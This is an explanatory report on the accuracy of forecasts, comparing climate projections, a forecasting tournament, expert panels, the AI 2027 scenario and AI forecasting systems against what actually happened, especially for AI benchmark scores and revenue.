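Here $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing from human causes, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square meter. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

In the best-known case, the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 overestimated warming by about 54 percent. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did, mainly because of methane and the industrial gases called halocarbons. Since $1.54/1.27\approx1.21$, the model overestimated the warming from a given amount of forcing by only about 21 percent, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

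The table gives skill scores for this and four other projections.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, high scenario | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, low scenario | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Sawyer 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

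Separating the errors can also make a projection look worse. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection was one of the most accurate for temperature, but two mistakes seem to have canceled out. Like several models of the time, it left out the delay in warming as the oceans absorb heat, so it was too sensitive to forcing. It also left out gases other than carbon dioxide, so it had too little forcing. The estimate of 0.41 is very uncertain, ranging from −0.26 to 0.90. Even J. S. Sawyer's projection, which did well on both measures, was partly lucky, according to a summary of the study on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists.

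These simple models could work for decades because the physics stayed the same. In 2017, as in 1970, temperature responded almost in proportion to forcing as long as forcing changed slowly. Someone forecasting AI could separate errors in a similar way by stating how much computing power they expect developers to use. But an accurate forecast of computing power would help less, because the capability developers get from a given amount of it can change as methods improve.

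Hausfather and colleagues compared each projection only with a no-change baseline. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so a baseline that extended the trend would probably have done even worse than one that assumed no change. By the 1990s the world was visibly warming, and extending the trend would have given a baseline that was much harder to beat.

The study also did not test whether an average of climate models is more accurate than the individual models. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, began using the average of many models as its main projection. Hausfather and colleagues left that projection out of their main analysis because ten years of temperatures were too few to evaluate it.

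## A forecasting tournament checked after three years

The closest AI counterpart to the COVID-19 hubs is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some forecasts extended to 2100, but many others covered smaller developments whose outcomes would be known within a few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The pooled forecasts were much more accurate than a typical participant's, but no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

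### Who took part and how the organizers paid them

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had earned that status mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, as well as people who study existential risk in general.

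*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster group later merged with an expert group for another round of debate, after which everyone could revise their forecasts. Each team also wrote a summary of its arguments.

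The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. Questions that run to 2100 resolve too late for such prizes, so for long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known answers. They randomly assigned forecasters to predict either each other's forecasts or the outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group that expected neither kind of scoring. A weakness of the method is that someone who privately puts a risk at 30 percent, but expects everyone else to say 5 percent, scores better by answering 5. Forecasters also lose no points for an error they all share. This matters less for the 38 resolved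 questions, since the organizers could reward accuracy on those directly.

### Discussion and independence

Teams in the COVID-19 hubs built their models separately, but the tournament's organizers wanted people to talk to each other. Discussion can make forecasts more alike without improving the pooled forecast. In the earlier example, the three forecasts of 80, 100 and 150 have a mean that misses an outcome of 120 by 10. If each forecaster moves halfway toward the mean after a discussion, the forecasts become 95, 105 and 130. The average squared error falls from 967 to 317, but the mean still misses by 10. Pooling then seems to help less because the individual forecasts are better. Discussion improves the pooled forecast only if it moves the center of the group's forecasts closer to the outcome, for example because one person knows a fact that the others missed.

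Hadshar's figures for two questions show that the superforecasters' forecasts converged while the AI experts' diverged. One question asked when a single AI system would first meet four criteria, including passing a two-hour test of conversation against skilled questioners. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38 percent over the tournament, while the AI experts' rose by 35 percent. On the other question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42 percent and the AI experts' spread tripled. But only nine AI experts answered the question about dates and five answered the one about Bostrom, so one or two people could have caused the increases.

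Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither camp materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describe a rather thin discussion. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, in which feedback often took more than a week. Another commenter noted that 19 percent of the superforecasters and 51 percent of the experts dropped out, which could also have changed the spread of the forecasts.

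So the teams probably reduced independence less than their design would suggest. The participants' errors could still have been strongly correlated, since many had probably read the same reports on AI timelines. If any two participants' errors had a correlation of 0.5, 34 superforecasters would be equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters, and nine AI experts to 1.8. In that case, having so few AI experts would hardly affect how much averaging could achieve.

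### The pooled forecast against individuals and simple rules

The questions covered prices, test scores and the probabilities of rare events, so the raw errors were in different units. The institute therefore reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure a difference in scores relative to how much forecasters' scores vary. Its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, equates 1.82 standard deviations with the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles, as in a normal distribution. On that scale, a gain of one standard deviation would move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 84th.

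Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical scores. On these questions as a whole, pooling everyone's answers would therefore have improved accuracy far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

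The institute used the median, so this gain wasn't mathematically guaranteed, whereas it would have been for the squared error of a mean. The gain is therefore evidence that individual errors still canceled out at horizons of two to three years. But it is weak evidence of how large the remaining errors were. If all the participants had been badly wrong in similar ways, their scores would have differed little, and a small improvement could have amounted to one standard deviation. The figure is therefore not comparable with the hub's percentage reductions in error.

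The institute also compared the forecasts with two simple rules. One assumed no change, and the other extended the current trend.

| | Against the no-change rule | Against the trend rule |
|---|---|---|
| Individual participants | Did not beat it | Did not beat it |
| Median of participants | Weak evidence of beating it | Did not beat it |

The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule is nearly unbeatable on such questions. If it gives a catastrophe a probability of zero and the catastrophe doesn't occur, its Brier score is 0. A forecaster who said 3 percent gets a slightly worse score, 0.0009, even if 3 percent was a sensible estimate. The rule looks bad only when a catastrophe happens, and usually none does within three years. Tetlock's nuclear experts had the same difficulty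 at five years.

The comparison with the baselines covers several subjects, so a poor result over all 38 questions doesn't prove that the pooled forecast was worse than the trend on the AI questions. AI progressed fast enough that a no-change rule should have been easy to beat on those questions.

### AI progress and green technology

Participants clearly underestimated AI progress. Three of the resolved questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. Another was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities participants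 had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These probabilities are hard to interpret without knowing what outcome each one refers to. The Olympiad figure is the simplest, because the event either happens by a certain year or it doesn't. The superforecasters gave it about one chance in 43, and the experts gave it about one in 12. For a benchmark, the figure could be the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, or of a score within some range around it. A 9 percent chance of a score at least that high would mean that the result was a surprise. But 9 percent for one of ten equal ranges might reflect ignorance rather than confident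 pessimism, because a forecaster who considers all ten equally likely gives each one 10 percent.

The institute's summary doesn't specify which kind of probability it gives for the benchmarks, but its figure for MATH can be roughly checked against other evidence. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the experts' median forecast for 2024 was a score of 80 percent and their 95th percentile was 95 percent. A similar question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), resolved at 94.8 percent. If the tournament's question resolved at about the same score, the experts' probability of a score at least that high should have been about 5 percent, not 21.4. A probability of 21.4 percent would correspond to a score of around 87 or higher, assuming that the upper half of their distribution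 was roughly normal. So either the institute used a lower score for its question, or the figure covers a range of scores, or it is an average that a few optimistic experts pulled up. The institute does state that the scores on all three benchmarks were significantly higher than participants had anticipated.

On MATH, how skillful the experts look also depends on the baseline. In the middle of 2022, the best published score jumped from about 7 percent to 50 percent. A no-change rule would have predicted 50 percent for the end of 2024, about 45 points below the actual score of 94.8 percent. The experts' median missed by about 15 points, so they look skillful by comparison. But someone who had expected another 43 points every year would have reached the ceiling of 100 percent and missed by only about 5 points. Extending the trend still isn't a reliable method, because a trend measured just before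 the jump would have been nearly flat and produced a very poor forecast.

Participants made the opposite mistake on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and they greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
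|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tons a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Participants were therefore not simply pessimistic about technology. In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. These examples don't show whether experts are better or worse at forecasting technology in general. The superforecasters may just have been more cautious about change of any kind.

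Both groups erred in the same direction each time, which matters more for pooling because combining their forecasts could not cancel the error. A combined forecast would also have been closer to the superforecasters' view on AI, because there were more of them. At least 32 superforecasters answered the question about the date of advanced AI, while only nine of the 23 or 24 experts who did were AI specialists. All the AI misses could have had a single cause, faster progress in language models than almost anyone expected, so they are much weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be.

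The forecasts of what would drive AI progress also suggest a shared error. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with the assumptions of Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI trends. Epoch assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34 to 91 percent a year, while the superforecasters expected 6 to 11 percent and the experts 6 to 20 percent. Over three years, the superforecasters' highest rate would multiply spending by about 1.4, and Epoch's lowest rate would multiply it by about 2.4. Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch did. Epoch's figures are estimates rather than outcomes, but people who expected so little growth in spending would naturally have expected slower progress on benchmarks too.

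### Steinhardt's earlier forecasts of the same benchmarks

Some of the participants had a warning from the results of an earlier contest. In August 2021, a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of the best AI scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks on June 30 of each of the next four years. About 60 to 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays accurate forecasters. The table compares their forecasts for 2022 with the results.

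| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the crowd's 90 percent intervals. In 2021, the crowd had expected the MATH score to reach about 52 percent in 2025, but progress on that benchmark was about three years ahead of the forecast. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was aggressive.

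But the size of the miss on MATH depended on chance timing. The 50.3 percent came from Minerva, a language model that its developers announced on the day the question resolved. If they had waited one more day, the best score would still have been about 7 percent, and the crowd's 12.7 percent would have been too high. Benchmark scores can move in large jumps, so the answer to a single question about a score's level may depend heavily on the exact date it resolves. A hub that collects new outcomes every week averages out this luck.

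Each benchmark had a prize pool of only $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some of the distributions could be, so the interface may have caused some of the apparent overconfidence.

A year later, Steinhardt compared several crowds' forecasts, made in the summer of 2022, of the MATH and MMLU scores for June 30, 2023. The actual scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did best, narrowly ahead of Steinhardt's own forecast, for which the outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles. The Hypermind crowd did worst, even though it could update for about a month longer. Its range for MATH contained the result, but its forecast for MMLU was far too low. At one point its median for MMLU was 72.5 percent, while Steinhardt estimated that simply combining two published methods would score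 74.2 percent.

The pooled forecasts differed greatly in quality, although they all predicted the same numbers. Steinhardt, a well-informed person forecasting alone, did almost as well as the best crowd and much better than the worst. Two outcomes are too few to establish a ranking, but they show that pooling doesn't make up for a crowd's lack of relevant information.

Steinhardt ranked the tournament's AI experts below Metaculus, and its superforecasters between the experts and Hypermind. This part of the ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so Steinhardt used the newer Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the truth. In August 2023, Metaculus gave a 50 percent chance that the 2024 score on MMLU would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30 percent chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25 and 15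 percent. A well-calibrated 95th percentile should have only a 5 percent chance of being exceeded. The institute's results later supported ranking the experts above the superforecasters.

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were worse than their final ones. Their initial 95th percentile for 2024 was 55 percent, only about five points above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt suggests that they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran out of time, while the experts knew about it. By the final stage the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, but these were still too low, even though at least one participant had cited Steinhardt's experiment as a warning not to underestimate progress. Missed facts like this are the best argument for letting forecasters read and talk, since averaging more people who had all missed the result would not have helped.

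### Short-run records and long-run views

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. If the people who were right about 2024 had also agreed about 2100, a reader might have given their long-run views more weight. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate and inaccurate participants held about the same range of views.

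As a result, weighting forecasters by past performance barely changes the pooled answer. If the most accurate half of a panel puts a risk at 2, 4 and 12 percent, and the least accurate half gives the same three estimates, the average is 6 percent however much weight the accurate half gets.

Short-run accuracy could still be a sign of long-run accuracy despite this finding. The institute compared accuracy on near-term questions with beliefs about the distant future, and nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are right. Two people who give the same probability for an event in 2100 might also differ greatly in how well they would forecast events in 2035.

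The correlations may also be low because 38 questions measure forecasting ability poorly. If half of the variation in people's scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.2 will show up as about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a sample of 100 people. The questions also came from several fields, and someone's accuracy about hydrogen prices may have little to do with their understanding of AI.

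Other ways of weighting the forecasters would change the pooled estimate of risk. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the institute's announcement of the original results, so giving them more weight would lower the pooled estimate. Weighting people by their accuracy on the AI questions would instead favor the experts, whose median estimates of both risks were higher than the superforecasters'. Neither method has a long-run record to support it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that weights based on track records can substantially improve accuracy, but describes extending them to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

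The institute has since started a panel that forecasts AI progress repeatedly, which will produce outcomes faster than a single tournament can. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. These questions cover spending on computer research in the United States, the cost of hydrogen again, and whether Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1 percent chance of resolving yes, and the AI experts gave it 9 percent. The institute can then test whether the people who were most accurate over two or three years were also the most accurate over eight.

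## AI forecasts one to two years ahead by panels, scenario writers and AI systems

Since the tournament, several groups have made shorter-range forecasts of AI progress, and some can now be checked against outcomes. The median answers to a survey about 2025 were very close for two benchmarks but far too low for revenue. A panel of experts expected much slower progress on some benchmarks in 2026 than has already occurred, while a well-known scenario projected faster progress than occurred. AI systems have also become about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on general questions, though they too have underestimated AI progress.

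### A survey about the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest ran a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports 421 respondents, most of whom AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and X. About 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The group was self-selected and had high expectations of AI, though it included some accomplished forecasters.

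Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld covers simple computer tasks such as editing slides. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Other survey questions were about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

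| Measure | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (soon 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (soon 24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
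| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast beat a no-change baseline on every measure except public concern. On SWE-bench Verified, the margin was small if the baseline is 71.7 percent, the score of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was still open. Epoch AI doesn't compare the medians with a trend baseline or with the typical respondent's error, so its results show how accurate the pooled forecasts were but not how much pooling helped.

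The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual score before o3 came out and about 10 percent above it afterward. The overall median fell between the two because it combined forecasts from people who had seen the new result with forecasts from people who hadn't. The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI notes that two other recent models might have scored higher.

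Two mistakes were common among the few dozen respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts. Some called the benchmark hard without extending the recent trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of attracting scrutiny.

The survey gave respondents a starting revenue figure that was too low, which introduced a shared error into their forecasts. The figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents also underestimated growth. Their median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

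Respondents' forecasts were less accurate for the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. All three levels rose. The median respondent had given a 60 percent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent, but three outcomes that depend on one company's judgments are weak evidence of forecasting skill.

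On the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of the 80 percent intervals contained the outcome, as the last column of the table shows. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than similar coverage would be in the COVID-19 hubs, where a single model's intervals were checked against thousands of outcomes. Here, 111 to 149 people gave valid intervals for each question, and all of them were checked against the same outcome. If Cybench scores had been ten points lower, many of the intervals that missed would have been correct, even though the forecasts were the same.

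### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It sends the same panel a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month and repeats some questions to track how views change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The wave also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

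Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were already too low well before the year was over.

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Forecast | Date of forecast | Level already reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | below 32% (most panelists) | from August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert) | November–December 2025 | at least 33% soon after |
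| METR task length at 80% success | 3.4 hours (median expert) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

The FrontierMath row comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), an informal check by a member of the panel. Todd forecast scores of 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The actual score was already about 40 percent at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was close to the level Todd had expected in 2030.

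LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. (Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53 percent. The set of problems changes over time, which may explain the difference.)

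This miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The best four models had each solved one when the institute asked the question, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14 percent means about two problems, and solving three more raised the score to the level expected for 2030. Between them, the four earlier models had already solved three different problems, or 20 percent of the set. With so few problems, the score can rise sharply without a comparable rise in general ability.

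### Task lengths and the trend

The question about METR task length shows most clearly how the panel used the trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives an AI system more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. METR then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task. The 80 percent task length is the length at which the curve gives the system an 80 percent chance of success, so it is shorter than the more familiar 50 percent length.

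The best 80 percent length was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave began on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

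The experts' median is about what the long-run trend would have predicted. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that 50 percent task lengths doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and METR describes the trend for 80 percent lengths as very similar. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, while doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of 6. Anyone extending the trend still had to decide how many years of data to use.

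The experts expected a sharp slowdown in later years. Their median date for an 80 percent length of eight hours was 2030, which implies roughly one doubling every three years from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months. These rates are only a rough guide to what panelists believed, because medians from separate questions may not describe one consistent future.

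Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no newer result on METR's page on October 6. The tasks have become too easy to measure the best models precisely, and METR warns that measured task lengths above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

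Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an indirect estimate by converting scores on a broader index of AI capability into METR's unit. It puts the best 80 percent length on September 1 at 26.7 hours, about eight times the experts' median for the end of the year. But this is beyond the range in which METR trusts its own measurements, and Naam presents the number to criticize it. It is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for tasks in the company's real research work, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes. METR also cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The panel may therefore have greatly underestimated performance on the benchmark without underestimating how useful AI would be in practice.

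LEAP's revenue forecasts suggest that it also underestimated practical use of AI. Todd reports that its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7 percent.

### Why two panels differed on FrontierMath

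The AI Digest respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent at the end of 2025. Most LEAP panelists expected less than 32 percent, even though they answered more than half a year later and about a date one year further away. Both groups were large, so a shortage of forecasters can't explain the gap.

Part of the reason may be who took part. AI Digest's readers mostly worked in AI or followed it closely, while 157 of the 277 experts in LEAP's second wave were economists or think tank researchers. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than other respondents, so a panel with fewer such people would have a lower median.

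The groups also saw different evidence. Many AI Digest respondents answered just after o3 had raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. OpenAI ran that test itself, and o3's best result in Epoch AI's later tests was 18.7 percent, so someone looking at the official scores in the summer of 2025 would have seen a smaller jump.

Todd gives a third explanation, that forecasters did not know which trend to extend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. Todd also treated every percentage point gained as an equal step, although on a benchmark like this, going from 2 to 4 percent can take about as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

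One way to allow for this is to extend the trend in the odds of solving a problem, $p/(1-p)$, rather than in the score $p$. A score of 40.7 percent corresponds to odds of 0.69. Starting from 18.7 percent, the odds tripled during 2025, and another tripling would give 67 percent at the end of 2026. Starting from the 2 percent before o3, the odds grew 34-fold, and repeating that would give 96 percent. The actual score in September 2026 was 94 percent. Nobody could have made this calculation in the summer of 2025, because it uses the score from the end of that year. But it shows how much a trend baseline depends on its starting point, since the two starting scores are only about a month apart.

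Nobody asked both groups the same question on the same day, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed. If the choice of trend was the main cause, it was a shared error that a larger panel of the same kind would also have made.

### A scenario that was too fast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. It included numerical predictions that could later be compared with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) made that comparison for the first year.

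A scenario describes a single path without prediction intervals, so Lifland and Kokotajlo measured how fast events were moving along that path. A measure that takes 12 months to make six months of the scenario's progress has a pace of 0.5. In February 2026, they estimated the overall pace of the numerical measures at about 0.65. A preliminary estimate in July, based on more data, was about 0.75. A year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months at the first pace and 16 months at the second.

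The overall figure depends heavily on how one combines the measures. In the February grading, averages over categories of prediction ranged from 0.58 to 0.66, while the individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The grading's conclusion that the scenario was too fast is more secure than any single figure, because all of them are below 1.

Individual measures differed widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR task length grew at 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the forecast, because the original graph contained an error.

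Although the scenario was too fast overall, its numbers for revenue, an important measure, were much too low. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion.

*AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents both overestimated SWE-bench Verified, so averaging the two would not have removed that error. The scenario forecast revenue much better than the survey, whose median for three companies combined was lower than the scenario's figure for OpenAI alone. Todd also points out that the scenario described what its authors considered most likely, not their median expectation. If delays are more probable than speed-ups, the median date for a development is later than the most likely date, so the authors should have expected some of the delay relative to the scenario.

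### Choosing the best forecast afterward

Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate recent forecasts of AI, and some individuals did much better than their panels. But among several hundred forecasts, some will be close to the outcome by luck, so these results alone don't show that people should listen to the best single forecasters instead of the median.

If 421 equally skilled people forecast a benchmark score, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the median of their forecasts will miss by about half a point on average. The closest individual forecast will miss by about 0.03 points. But on the next question, the person who made that forecast has an expected error of 8 points, the same as everyone else, while the median's is still about half a point.

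A shared error makes the closest individual look even more impressive. If all 421 people also share an error that makes their forecasts 15 points too low, the median misses by about 15 points, while the closest individual still misses by only about 0.1. Nobody in this example has any special insight. The closest individual is about 150 times as accurate as the median because their own error happens to cancel the shared one.

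Real forecasters differ in skill, and someone who repeatedly gives higher numbers than the rest may understand AI better. Showing this requires choosing the person before the outcomes are known, then comparing their later forecasts with the later median. Choosing by general outlook would not have worked in the AI Digest survey. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

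Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, was one of the best forecasters of 2025, coming third in the survey. In January 2026, when the best measured 50 percent METR task length was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The forecast was deliberately above the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra had apparently made the same kind of error as the panels.

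### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts cheaply enough for anyone to combine dozens of them. The main comparison with skilled humans is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices and economic statistics, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the median of the superforecasters' forecasts. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would appear by chance 41 percent of the time if the two were equally accurate. Failing to find a difference does not prove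 that there is none, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters made them in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the superforecasters with AI systems that later answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. This is a real limitation, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

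A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare one AI model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. This objection applies less to the Cassi system, which is an ensemble. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final answer. Cassi's score doesn't show how much of its accuracy comes from combining models and how much from better research.

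### Shared information and the gain from combining systems

On the market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. That price is already a pooled forecast, so a forecaster has to improve on it to be useful. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the price with 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests.

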